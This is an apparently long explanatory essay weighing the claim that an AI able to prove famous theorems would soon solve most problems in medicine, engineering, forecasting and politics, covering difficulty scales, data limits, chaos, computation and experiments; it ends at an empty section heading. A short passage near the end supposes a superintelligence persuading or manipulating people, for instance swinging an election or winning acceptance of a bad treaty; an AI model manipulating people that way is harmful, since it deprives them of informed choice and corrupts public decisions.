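1. Problems inside and outside mathematics share one scale of difficulty, and a system that can solve a problem can also solve every easier one.
2. Problems outside mathematics have a highest difficulty.
3. Those problems remain open because nobody has thought about them well enough.
4. Once AI ability rises above the human level, it soon passes that highest difficulty.

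An example with invented numbers shows how the premises lead to the conclusion. Suppose the best human experts have an ability of 10, and the hardest problem outside mathematics has a difficulty of 30. An AI system starts at 10 in 2027 and gains 10 a year. Write $a(t)$ for its ability at time $t$, $d_p$ for the difficulty of problem $p$, and $w_p$ for the time that everything except thinking takes, such as trials and construction. The system solves the problem at time

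$$T_p = \min\{t : a(t) \ge d_p\} + w_p$$

The system's ability reaches 30 in 2029. If the other work never takes more than a year, the system has solved every problem outside mathematics by 2030.

This prediction fails if any of the premises is false. If there is no single scale, the system might have an ability of 100 in algebra and 12 in biology, and its ability in algebra would not predict when it cures a disease. If problems outside mathematics can be much harder than 30, and are spread evenly from 10 to 1,000, a system at 30 can solve only about 2% of them. If doctors have to test a treatment for 25 years, the hardest diseases will have no proven cure before 2054, however clever the inventor. And if ability rises by only 0.1 a year, it will take 200 years to reach 30.

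The second premise is stronger than necessary, because the argument only requires nearly all problems outside mathematics to be below some fixed level of difficulty, and a few could be endlessly hard. The conclusion could also be true for other reasons. Developers might train a system in each field separately until it solved most of the problems there, but its success in mathematics would then not indicate that it would soon solve most problems in other fields.

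### Whether other fields have a hardest problem

The best evidence for a single scale is the general factor in benchmark scores, but benchmarks consist mostly of questions that somebody has already answered. Nobody has cured Alzheimer's disease or settled P versus NP, so ranking one against the other takes a judgement that goes beyond this evidence.

The case that problems have a maximum difficulty is stronger, at least in engineering, because physical law limits what any machine can do. For example, a heat engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most $1 - 300/600$, or half, of its heat into work. If engineers have already built one that reaches 45%, even a superintelligence can't improve it much. Most practical problems also need only a good enough answer. A bridge that carries its traffic is acceptable even if a slightly lighter one was possible, whereas a nearly correct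 proof doesn't settle a conjecture.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the point at which such improvements run out technological maturity. A civilisation reaches it when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible. In 2003 he wrote that the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop any technology people can already foresee, including the means to end ageing and disease. The concept of technological maturity makes the second premise easier to believe, since it describes a state in which little technology remains to be invented. But it doesn't show how hard that state is to reach, and it leaves out problems that aren't technological, such as how two countries can share a river without fighting over it.

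Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense". The basic equations fit on a page or two, but so do the standard axioms of mathematics, and there is no limit to how hard the problems that follow from those axioms can be. Simple laws therefore don't guarantee that problems in physics, or in the chemistry and biology that depend on it, are easy.

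### How much a fast mind could learn from little data

Yudkowsky's remark comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that is probably the best-known defence of the third premise. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each change makes a star exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells.

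After years of studying the grid, physicists and cryptographers have two main theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 digits are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. The third grid contains information about how the objects accelerate. By the fifth, the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

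The grids turn out to be frames of a video from aliens who are simulating the human world. People eventually gain access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and build tiny machines in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years for the people but three days for the aliens, whose thinking is about 60 billion times slower.

The moral is that a superintelligence could do the same to us. Yudkowsky claims that one with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that each binary digit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but this limit still allows a lot to be learned from little data. Twenty digits could in principle pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and a single webcam frame contains millions of digits, though many are redundant.

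The theoretical maximum is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and updates the weights as data arrive. Yudkowsky is right that even his brilliant civilisation falls far short of it, which suggests that human reasoning is far below the maximum. But Solomonoff induction would require infinite computing power, so this gap doesn't show how much better than humans a real machine could reason.

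Another weakness of the story as evidence is that its author wrote both the message and the solution. He could make sure the digits contained what the physicists needed, whereas data from nature may not contain what a scientist needs. The computational physicist titotal accepts that a few frames might reveal a three-dimensional world and an accelerating apple, but argues that they could not show that masses attract one another. Even within the story, people learn much of the aliens' physics from experiments the aliens have already done, and they need laboratories and someone to mix the contents of some vials. So the story makes it plausible that a better mind would learn more from each experiment, but gives little reason to think such a mind could do without experiments.

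Forecasting contests provide some evidence that better thinking can make up for a lack of data. Kaj Sotala discusses them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). In the Good Judgement Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date. The best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data.

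The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is

$$B = 2(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other volunteers 0.37. Those are the scores of people who always give about 65% and 57% to whatever actually happens. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81%. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

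Poor thinking, then, had been holding most people back on these questions. But careful readers of the news could make progress on them, whereas the most important fact about an untested drug may not be written down anywhere.

### How far and how fast ability could rise

The classic argument for a rapid rise in machine intelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile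 enough to tell people how to control it.

Good opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But his definition already includes most of the first premise, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would be good at medicine as well as mathematics. His argument is about what would happen after someone built it, so it doesn't help decide whether a system that proves famous theorems is such a machine.

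It also leaves the speed of the explosion open. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, five doublings take about 23 months. If improvements get harder to find and each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 13 years. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first case fits the fourth premise well. Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Learning about the brain takes observation as well as reasoning.

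Sotala asks how far and how quickly a machine could surpass human experts. He starts from research on human expertise, which finds that experts rarely work through every option. They recognise a situation and know what usually works in it, as a firefighter does at a typical garage fire. When the situation is unfamiliar, they imagine what might happen next. A machine could do both better by learning more patterns and by imagining more possibilities in greater detail. Critics reply that noise and complexity limit how far ahead anyone can predict. Sotala agrees, but sees no reason to think people are anywhere near those limits.

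He finds no good argument that AI's rise must take any substantial minimum time, and concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems becoming major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. This is a reason to prepare for a rapid rise but not much of a reason to expect one, since a rise that takes fifty years would be equally consistent with having no known minimum.

The same research also counts against the first premise. People become experts only where they get good feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well, which includes mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters. Shanteau lists clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers among those who perform badly. Parole decisions are not more intellectually demanding than mathematics, but parole officers get little feedback on them, and a person's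 future behaviour is hard to predict. If machines also need feedback, how soon they master a field depends on the feedback available as well as on how intellectually demanding the field is.

### What evolution did not prepare people for

Another argument is that machines will overtake people in mathematics especially early. Natural selection improved the abilities that helped our ancestors survive and have children, such as seeing, walking, and guessing what other people intend. Until very recently, being able to prove theorems didn't help anyone have more children, so mathematical ability is probably a by-product of other skills. By the time a machine matches us at the abilities that evolution improved, it should already be far better than us at mathematics and engineering, where evolution gave us no such advantage.

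In *How good are humans at mathematics?*, Jacobs gives another reason to think that human intelligence in general is not very high. Evolution is extremely slow compared with the growth of a civilisation, so a species that becomes just clever enough to develop technology will do so before evolution can make it much cleverer. Elephants and chimpanzees never got that far, and even *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years. If Jacobs is right, people are only slightly above the minimum intelligence needed to develop technology, and there is no particular reason for machine intelligence to stop at our level, which supports the fourth premise.

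In December 2023, Jacobs thought language models were impressive at ordinary language but unable to do mathematics. He still expected AI to surpass people at it soon, because a model's intuition could guide a search for proofs. If a proof has 20 steps, with 100 plausible choices at each step, a blind search has to consider up to $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, sequences. If a model can narrow each choice to two options, about a million sequences remain.

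Jacobs's forecast was good, but his explanation weakens the case for early solutions to other problems. He thought that a model would not need to be very smart to do mathematics well. If mathematics is hard for people mainly because evolution did not select for it, and easy for machines because they can search and check, then a famous proof is weaker evidence of general intelligence when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person.

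The evolutionary argument applies to much more than mathematics. Our ancestors didn't write contracts, design computer chips or balance accounts either, so machines should overtake people early in all of these. They should be slower to overtake us at calming a frightened child or walking across a muddy field. The argument would also have led us to expect AI to become superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world, an order Snider calls a coincidence. But the argument supports an early solution only to technical problems. It also doesn't predict how large a machine's lead will be, and mathematicians do use abilities that evolution tuned, such as language and spatial imagination.

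### Whether mathematics falls first or last

A mathematician in an online discussion of AI predicted that people might create a superintelligence and finish building a Dyson sphere before anyone had solved all the Millennium Prize Problems. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures nearly all its energy. One around the sun would supply roughly 20 trillion times as much power as people use today.

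The reason for the prediction is that nobody can tell how much new theory an open problem requires. In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first known proof in 1994, and it depends on whole subjects that Fermat could not have imagined. The mathematician thinks people working on the Millennium problems might have been in Fermat's position.

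The two predictions are compatible. The evolutionary argument is about where machines first overtake people, while the Dyson-sphere prediction is about which problems are solved last. A system could become better than every mathematician in 2026 and still be working on one of the seven problems in 2100, after doing everything engineers had asked of it. The early-solution claim depends on something like the second prediction, because it requires mathematical problems to remain open after those in other fields are solved.

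The Riemann proof doesn't refute the Dyson-sphere prediction, because the prediction was about all seven problems and P versus NP is still open. But the proof is hard to reconcile with the view that all problems lie on one scale of difficulty and the easier ones are solved first. The Riemann hypothesis was proved while doctors still had no cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the early-solution claim treats finding that cure as the easier problem. Supporters of the claim can reasonably reply that a cure also requires years of trials, but they would then be giving up the third premise for medicine, because the trials, rather than thinking, would be the obstacle.

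Similarly, a superintelligence might design a Dyson sphere in an afternoon, but building it could mean taking apart a small planet. The problem may be easier than P versus NP if solving it only requires a workable design, but collecting the energy could take centuries even for a system that finds the design trivial.

### Alexandr Wang's version

On 22 November 2026, two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Wang published a post on X that applies the argument to current AI systems. His example is o3, which succeeded on the AIME two years earlier. It could already solve problems that demanded more intelligence than most engineers and business people need at work, but it still couldn't do their jobs. Wang thinks it lacked context, practical know-how and knowledge of each field, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", as quoted by Hindustan Times. Developers have since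 supplied much of what was missing, and Wang describes coding as "nearly solved" in the extracts in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

He expects the same thing to happen with research. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, his main premise is that the hardest problems in nearly every major academic field are easier than the Riemann Hypothesis. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and he says many physicists would agree that the discovery of the bomb was a "homework problem" by comparison. He also calls AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann Hypothesis, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He therefore expects AI systems to be intelligent enough to take over that research and speed up nearly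 every other field.

Wang's argument depends on its first premise, that one scale of difficulty covers all these problems and applies to machines as well as people. If so, the proof is supposed to show that AI can already solve problems harder than any in nearly every other field, and Wang doesn't need to predict how fast ability will rise. Without that premise, he can infer only that AI has become extraordinarily good at mathematics.

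The AIME precedent is weaker than it looks because developers replaced o3 with models trained much further, including on programming tasks with automatic checks, rather than just giving o3 better information. That training may have improved the models' ability to reason about software as well as their knowledge of it. To find out, researchers could give o3 the tools, documents and instructions that programmers give to the newest models. If o3 then did nearly as well as those models, Wang would be right that intelligence wasn't the obstacle. If it still failed at most of the work, the later models must have gained abilities that success on the AIME hadn't required.

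The physics of the atomic bomb may have been easier than the Riemann Hypothesis, but most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories and on producing enriched uranium and plutonium. Better physicists might have saved some time, but they would still have needed the material. Wang partly allows for this by listing "plumbing" and experimentation among the remaining gaps. His post therefore supports the claim that intelligence will soon stop being the obstacle in most fields, but it doesn't show that solutions will arrive soon, because that depends on how long the plumbing and the experiments take.

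### How to test the claim

People can argue about the early-solution claim indefinitely unless they agree what "most" and "early" mean. They could begin by asking specialists in 20 fields outside mathematics to name ten open problems per field and write down in advance what would count as solving each one. Mathematicians would draw up a matching list of 200. At least half of each list could be problems that have been open for 20 years or more, to stop anyone from padding it with nearly solved problems. A solution would mean an answer and a demonstration that it is right.

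Time should be counted from when a system first beats leading specialists at their own work in most of the 20 fields, as judged by people who don't know which work came from the machine. "Early" could then mean within five years. Counting from a famous proof would assume that success in mathematics marks the arrival of superintelligence, which is part of what is being tested. Wang makes that assumption, so his version can have a separate deadline of November 2031.

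"Most" ordinarily means more than half, which here is at least 101 of the 200 problems outside mathematics. Solving that many would be an astonishing achievement, but examiners could still compare systems on the other 99. For mathematics to be the only measure of ability left, a system would have to solve nearly all of the 200, say 180, while many more than 20 problems on the mathematicians' list stayed open.

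If AI systems missed the target, we could tell from the unsolved problems which premise had failed. If specialists found that 80 of them had convincing proposed solutions that still needed a clinical trial or a new telescope to test them, Wang would be right about intelligence and the third premise would be wrong. If AI had instead settled most of the mathematical list, and nobody had a promising idea for those 80 problems, the mistake would more likely be the assumption of a single scale.

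## What reasoning alone cannot supply

The early-solution claim assumes that problems outside mathematics remain open because nobody has thought about them well enough. In mathematics this is nearly always true, since the axioms and definitions already contain everything a proof requires. Elsewhere, even a perfect thinker may lack a fact, a precise measurement, enough computing power, the time to run an experiment, or other people's consent. Greater intelligence makes up for some of these shortages much better than others.

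### Facts that nobody has

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already do many things nearly as well as possible. According to the extracts in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that disputes their view, they think many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance events and can't be removed by skill. One of their examples is predicting elections and other political events, which they expect AI will never do much better than trained people, especially teams using simple software. Chess is different because every fact is on the board, and people lose to machines mainly because they are slower.

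The Brier score, which the Good Judgement Project used to grade its forecasters, shows what they mean. Suppose that everything anyone knows about an event gives it a probability of $q$, and a forecaster says $p$. The expected score, where lower is better, is

$$E[B] = 2q(1-q) + 2(p-q)^2$$

A perfect forecaster says $q$, which makes the second term zero, but nobody can remove the first term. If $q$ is 70%, the perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.42, and the expected score of a person who says 60% is 0.44. A superintelligence could therefore improve on that person by only 0.02.

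A new fact can improve a forecast much more than perfect judgement can. Suppose a private poll has an even chance of raising the probability to 95% or lowering it to 45%. A perfect forecaster who has read the poll expects an average score of 0.295. This is an improvement of 0.125, about six times the improvement from perfect judgement. "Irreducible" error is therefore error that can't be reduced without new information.

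Nobody can observe $q$, so it is easy to mistake a limit of human ability for a limit on what can be predicted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. People had been stuck on this problem for decades, but they were nowhere near the irreducible error. The example is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that a field has reached its limit. It is a weaker reason to expect better election forecasts, because a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, while an election can depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

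Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for a test of abstract puzzles called ARC, argues more generally that intelligence has an upper bound. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. Improving that ratio is like "making the ball rounder", and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

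In a game where players identify one object from a million by asking yes-or-no questions, the best possible player needs 20 questions. A player who needs 200 could become ten times as efficient, but one who needs 22 has almost no room to improve. Chollet thinks clever people are fairly close to the best player. Machines will be faster and have better memories, but he says people can get most of the same benefits from computers and notebooks.

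Towell cites human performance on ARC as evidence for Chollet's view. People score about 85% after seeing very few examples, and AI systems used to score much lower. The best AI systems have since caught up on the first version of the test, but they train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, so their scores don't show that they learn as efficiently as people do.

Towell's main objection is that a notebook can't replace working memory. People can think about only around seven things at once. They can write down 500 measurements, but they still have to compare them a few at a time, and some patterns can't be seen that way. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of ten switches are up. If all the settings are equally likely, someone who watches any nine of the switches learns nothing about whether the lamp is on. People can work out this rule because it is simple.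 Towell thinks that protein folding, climate and drug design contain patterns that also involve many things at once but have no such simple rule.

He also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no method of learning beats any other on average across all possible problems. If human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, they must do badly on some others. The theorem is of limited use here because it counts every possible problem equally, including those with no pattern. The argument about memory is stronger. A commenter in *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* makes a similar argument. The commenter accepts that the returns to intelligence probably diminish eventually, but expects this to happen later for machines because they lack the biological constraints on brains.

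Even if Chollet is right about individual minds, machines might still achieve far more than people. An economics blogger who takes his view seriously gives three reasons.

A company can run more copies of an AI model whenever it builds another data centre, while the number of human experts depends on birth rates and years of training. More copies help with any problem that requires a lot of work, but if a perfect forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, a thousand copies of it would give the same estimate.

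Machines might also pick up tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at Zeiss can fully explain how the company makes them, because hundreds of employees each know different tricks. Cameras and sensors could record what such workers do, and an AI system could look for patterns and suggest small experiments. But the gain would come largely from collecting new facts and running those experiments, which partly supports the view that reasoning alone isn't enough.

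The last reason is that the world may contain regularities that machines can use even though they are too complex for people to understand. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer hold a conversation, and language models then learned to do it without anyone stating the rules. If economies have similar regularities, as they might, some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible could be reduced. But language models learned from trillions of words, and far less data is available for some other problems, such as predicting American presidential elections, of which there have been only 60.

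### Chaos

Knowing the laws of a system isn't always enough to predict it. In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta$ in the starting measurements grows to about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, it lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. Data a thousand times more precise then extend the forecast by $\ln(1000)/0.35$, or about 20 days, and data a million times more precise extend it by about 40 days. Extending it by a year would require data about $10^{55}$ times more precise. Amodei accepts this limit and expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only marginally further ahead than today's computers can.

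This formula still allows forecasts of any length if the measurements are good enough. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that weather forecasts have a finite range, however good the measurements. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that his better-known equations of 1963 can't show this limit, because they don't describe how flows of different sizes affect one another. In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies spread to larger ones. Errors also double faster in smaller eddies, which is why the range is finite, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*.

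Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a network of weather stations can measure features 100 kilometres across, and its forecasts last 8 days. A network that can measure features half that size adds 4 days. Halving the size again adds only 2 days, because errors in smaller features spread faster, and the next halving adds 1. The total is

$$8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + \dots = 16$$

days, and no network, however fine, can forecast further than that. *The real butterfly effect* reviews evidence that Lorenz meant this barrier when he spoke of a butterfly's wings, and that it may exist in fluids that obey the Navier–Stokes equations. A system could therefore settle the Millennium Prize question about those equations and still have no idea whether it will rain in Paris two months from now.

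In practice, weather forecasts are no better than the seasonal average after about two weeks, according to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024). Whether better reasoning could extend that limit is less certain. Critics object that Lorenz's model simplifies the atmosphere to two dimensions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large weather features, which are easier to measure, may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest eddies.

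*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) contests the two-week limit. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and the resulting predictions were accurate for at least 33 days. This suggests that suitable starting conditions exist, but the researchers found them using weather that had already happened, and nobody yet knows how to find them in time for a real forecast. AI weather models may also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether this is a strength or a flaw.

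Another reply is that people often don't need to predict a chaotic system if they can control it. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A cyclist can't predict which way the bicycle will wobble a minute from now, but stays upright by making small corrections. This works for an engineer who can adjust a machine many times a second, but not for someone who can only watch, such as a pollster before an election.

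### Problems that take too many steps

Sometimes all the facts are available but the calculation is too long. Suppose a plan requires $n$ yes-or-no decisions, and the only way to find the best plan is to check all $2^n$ combinations. A million is about $2^{20}$, so a computer a million times more powerful can handle only 20 more decisions. If today's computers can manage 50, the new one can manage 70. (Undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, are a separate matter and rarely get in the way of practical work.)

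Gwern discusses an argument that this makes superintelligence unimportant. According to the argument, most useful tasks are hard in this sense, so the most intelligent system can solve only slightly bigger problems than its rivals and will gain only slightly from doing so. The technologist Ramez Naam applied a version of this argument to AI research. If the effort of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as its designers could produce one only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level.

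Gwern replies that the system could do better by copying itself. Naam's model also keeps computing power fixed, while a capable system could get more. Gwern's more important objection is that Naam confuses the hardest version of a problem with the version people need to solve.

One way to avoid the hardest version of a problem is to accept an approximate answer. In a well-known variant of the traveller's problem from the beginning of this reference, the traveller wants the shortest route through all the cities. No known method finds it quickly in every case, but researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007, they also had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is equivalent to less than 5 extra kilometres on a journey of 10,000.

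Another way is to change the problem. Recognising every object in a busy warehouse is hard for a robot, so the owners put barcodes on the floor. A spy who can't break a code by factoring a huge number may be able to steal the key.

Small advantages can also have large consequences. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with Komodo, a 2016 chess program rated 3358. At these ratings, Komodo would be expected to win about 94% of games, but about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a company that makes slightly better decisions than its competitors every day could pull far ahead.

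These replies work well against the claim that complexity makes AI weak, but less well when only an exact answer will do. Anyone trying to reverse a cryptographic hash, for example, gains nothing from a guess that is 99.9% right. Approximate methods also occasionally give wrong answers without warning, so someone still has to test the result.

There may also be a limit to how far extra computing power can raise intelligence. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that training a mind at the top of the human IQ range takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one at the bottom, about 90 points lower. If each further 45 points requires ten times as much, an IQ of 3,000 would take about $10^{64}$ times as much as an average one. The essay concludes that such a mind may be physically impossible. That limit wouldn't reassure Gwern, who argues only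 that AI can get well above the human level.

### Experiments and construction

Many problems require someone to do things in the physical world and wait for the results. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program, also describes this kind of delay. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

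$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, and 30% of that time is thinking. Infinitely fast thought would still leave seven years of laboratory work and trials, so the programme would be only 1.4 times as fast. Here is how long a ten-year project takes if its share of thinking is larger:

| Share that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
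| 30% | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

When thinking is a small share of the work, nearly all the benefit of better thinking comes from the first tenfold improvement. A much cleverer system would hardly finish any sooner than a moderately clever one, so the time a system takes to develop a drug would be a poor measure of its intelligence.

Amodei describes the same effect in economic terms. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he suggests asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps when something else is the limit. The limits he lists include data, the speed of cells and machines, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Because experiments often have to be done in sequence, he thinks a cancer cure may have a minimum development time that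 no amount of intelligence can shorten.

He is nevertheless very optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could arrive at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

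Amdahl's law applies to steps that must happen in sequence, but many of these discoveries are independent. If they account for half of all progress and come ten times as fast while everything else stays the same, yearly progress rises to $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$ times its old level. Any resulting treatments would still need trials. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and his figures are informed guesses, but the evidence from CRISPR doesn't depend on them.

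Better thinking can also shorten the rest of the work, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose the seven years consist of 14 rounds of experiments that take six months each. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a round, but a researcher who learns twice as much from each one needs only seven rounds, or three and a half years. Simulations could replace some of the rounds, and Amodei thinks AI might develop methods of testing cells in a dish that make some animal experiments unnecessary. He expects these obstacles to limit what AI can do at first, and AI to increasingly find ways around them.

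Simulations have limits too. Making one more precise usually means using smaller time steps, and halving the step doubles the work. A simulation of the human body also has to include whatever makes a drug harmful, and nobody may know what that is until patients take the drug. Showing directly that a treatment keeps people alive for five years takes at least five years. Regulators can accept a quicker proxy, such as a shrinking tumour, but proxies can mislead, as pulse can in patients on heart drugs.

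In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly cleverer than the best people for five to ten years. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote, saying that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. The objection matters most if much cleverer systems could eliminate the need for far more experiments than he expects. It matters much less for the final trial, which takes five years no matter who designed the drug.

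### Answers that people do not adopt

Some problems persist even though people already know what would solve them. *The hard problems for superintelligence* describes four kinds of problem as likely to stay difficult even for a very advanced AI: coordination, such as tackling climate change; habits, such as smoking; conflicts of value; and distribution, such as getting people to give up privileges. Its example of a distribution problem is hunger, which people could end without inventing anything.

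Climate change is difficult partly because each country does best if the others cut their emissions and it doesn't. They may all understand this already, and understanding it better doesn't change what each stands to gain. Conflicts of value are even harder to resolve. Two groups that regard the same hill as sacred may agree on every fact about it and still be in conflict. According to the essay, values are often the starting point of an argument rather than its conclusion, so a better argument seldom changes them.

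Some disputes over distribution have no stable solution. Suppose three regions decide by majority vote how to share 90 lorries of food. They could take 30 each, but two would do better to outvote the third and take 45 each. The region left with nothing could then offer one of the others 60 and keep 30. Whatever the division, some pair of regions can vote for another that gives both more. A superintelligence can't find a division that would survive every such vote, because none exists. It could suggest a fairer procedure, but the regions would have to agree to use it.

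Even when nobody objects to an answer, people take time to adopt it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method from developing it into useful products and from its spread through society. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

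Those who expect more from AI have two replies. The first is that technology can make agreement less necessary. If clean power becomes cheaper than coal, countries will cut emissions without anyone having to make a sacrifice. This is another case of changing the problem, and it probably works better for climate change than for a dispute over a sacred hill.

The other reply is that a superintelligence might be extraordinarily persuasive. *The hard problems for superintelligence* mentions a debate in which the podcaster Liron Shapira was asked whether such a system could have changed the outcome of the 2024 American presidential election, and he said of course it could. The essay argues that this is much less obvious for a system with great but limited powers, because clever opponents or unexpected events might defeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained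 people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that predictions of AI manipulating elections haven't come true. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their prediction about persuasion. Researchers have begun to test that prediction.

If such a system existed, it would be dangerous. It could persuade people to accept a bad peace treaty as easily as a good one, so their agreement would no longer be evidence that the treaty was fair. Much would depend on who controlled the system. If two governments each had one, their efforts might cancel out or leave their citizens angrier than before.

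These difficulties matter less if solving a problem only means finding an answer and showing that it is right. But then the claim that a superintelligence would quickly solve other problems means much less than most people would expect.

### Five problems and what holds them back

Several of these limits apply at once to most real problems. The main constraint is the one that would still cause the longest delay if thinking took no time.

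| Problem | Limit that binds | What better thinking could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | Computation | Find layouts close to the best possible |
| A new battery chemistry | Experiment and construction | Choose better materials to test |
| A cancer drug | Experiment | Avoid candidates that would fail in trials |
| Forecasting a close election | Missing information | Make better use of the polls |
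| Ending a famine | Agreement | Predict shortages and plan deliveries |

Chip design is the best case for the claim that a superintelligence would quickly solve other problems. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to place 20 components in 20 positions, so checking them all is impractical, but the manufacturer only needs a very good layout. Fast approximations help a great deal. Nvidia has announced an AI system that does a calculation in three seconds instead of three hours, with 94% accuracy. Engineers would still want to run the slow version before manufacturing, since a mistake could delay them by months.

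Exact calculations of how electrons behave in a new battery material quickly become impossible, but approximations are often good enough to choose candidates. Someone then has to build the battery and wear it out. If it must survive 1,000 charges and the laboratory manages two a day, the test takes 500 days. Heating the battery speeds up its ageing, but may damage it in ways that ordinary use would not. Testing a cancer drug takes even longer, and it is also uncertain how patients will react.

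In a close election, the most useful facts may not exist until the last few voters decide. A superintelligence might forecast many elections better than people do, but it would still have to give near-even odds on some.

In a famine, an AI system could plan a nearly perfect route for every lorry, but if soldiers have closed the road, the food will not arrive until someone persuades or forces them to open it.

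## What the same AI systems have done outside mathematics

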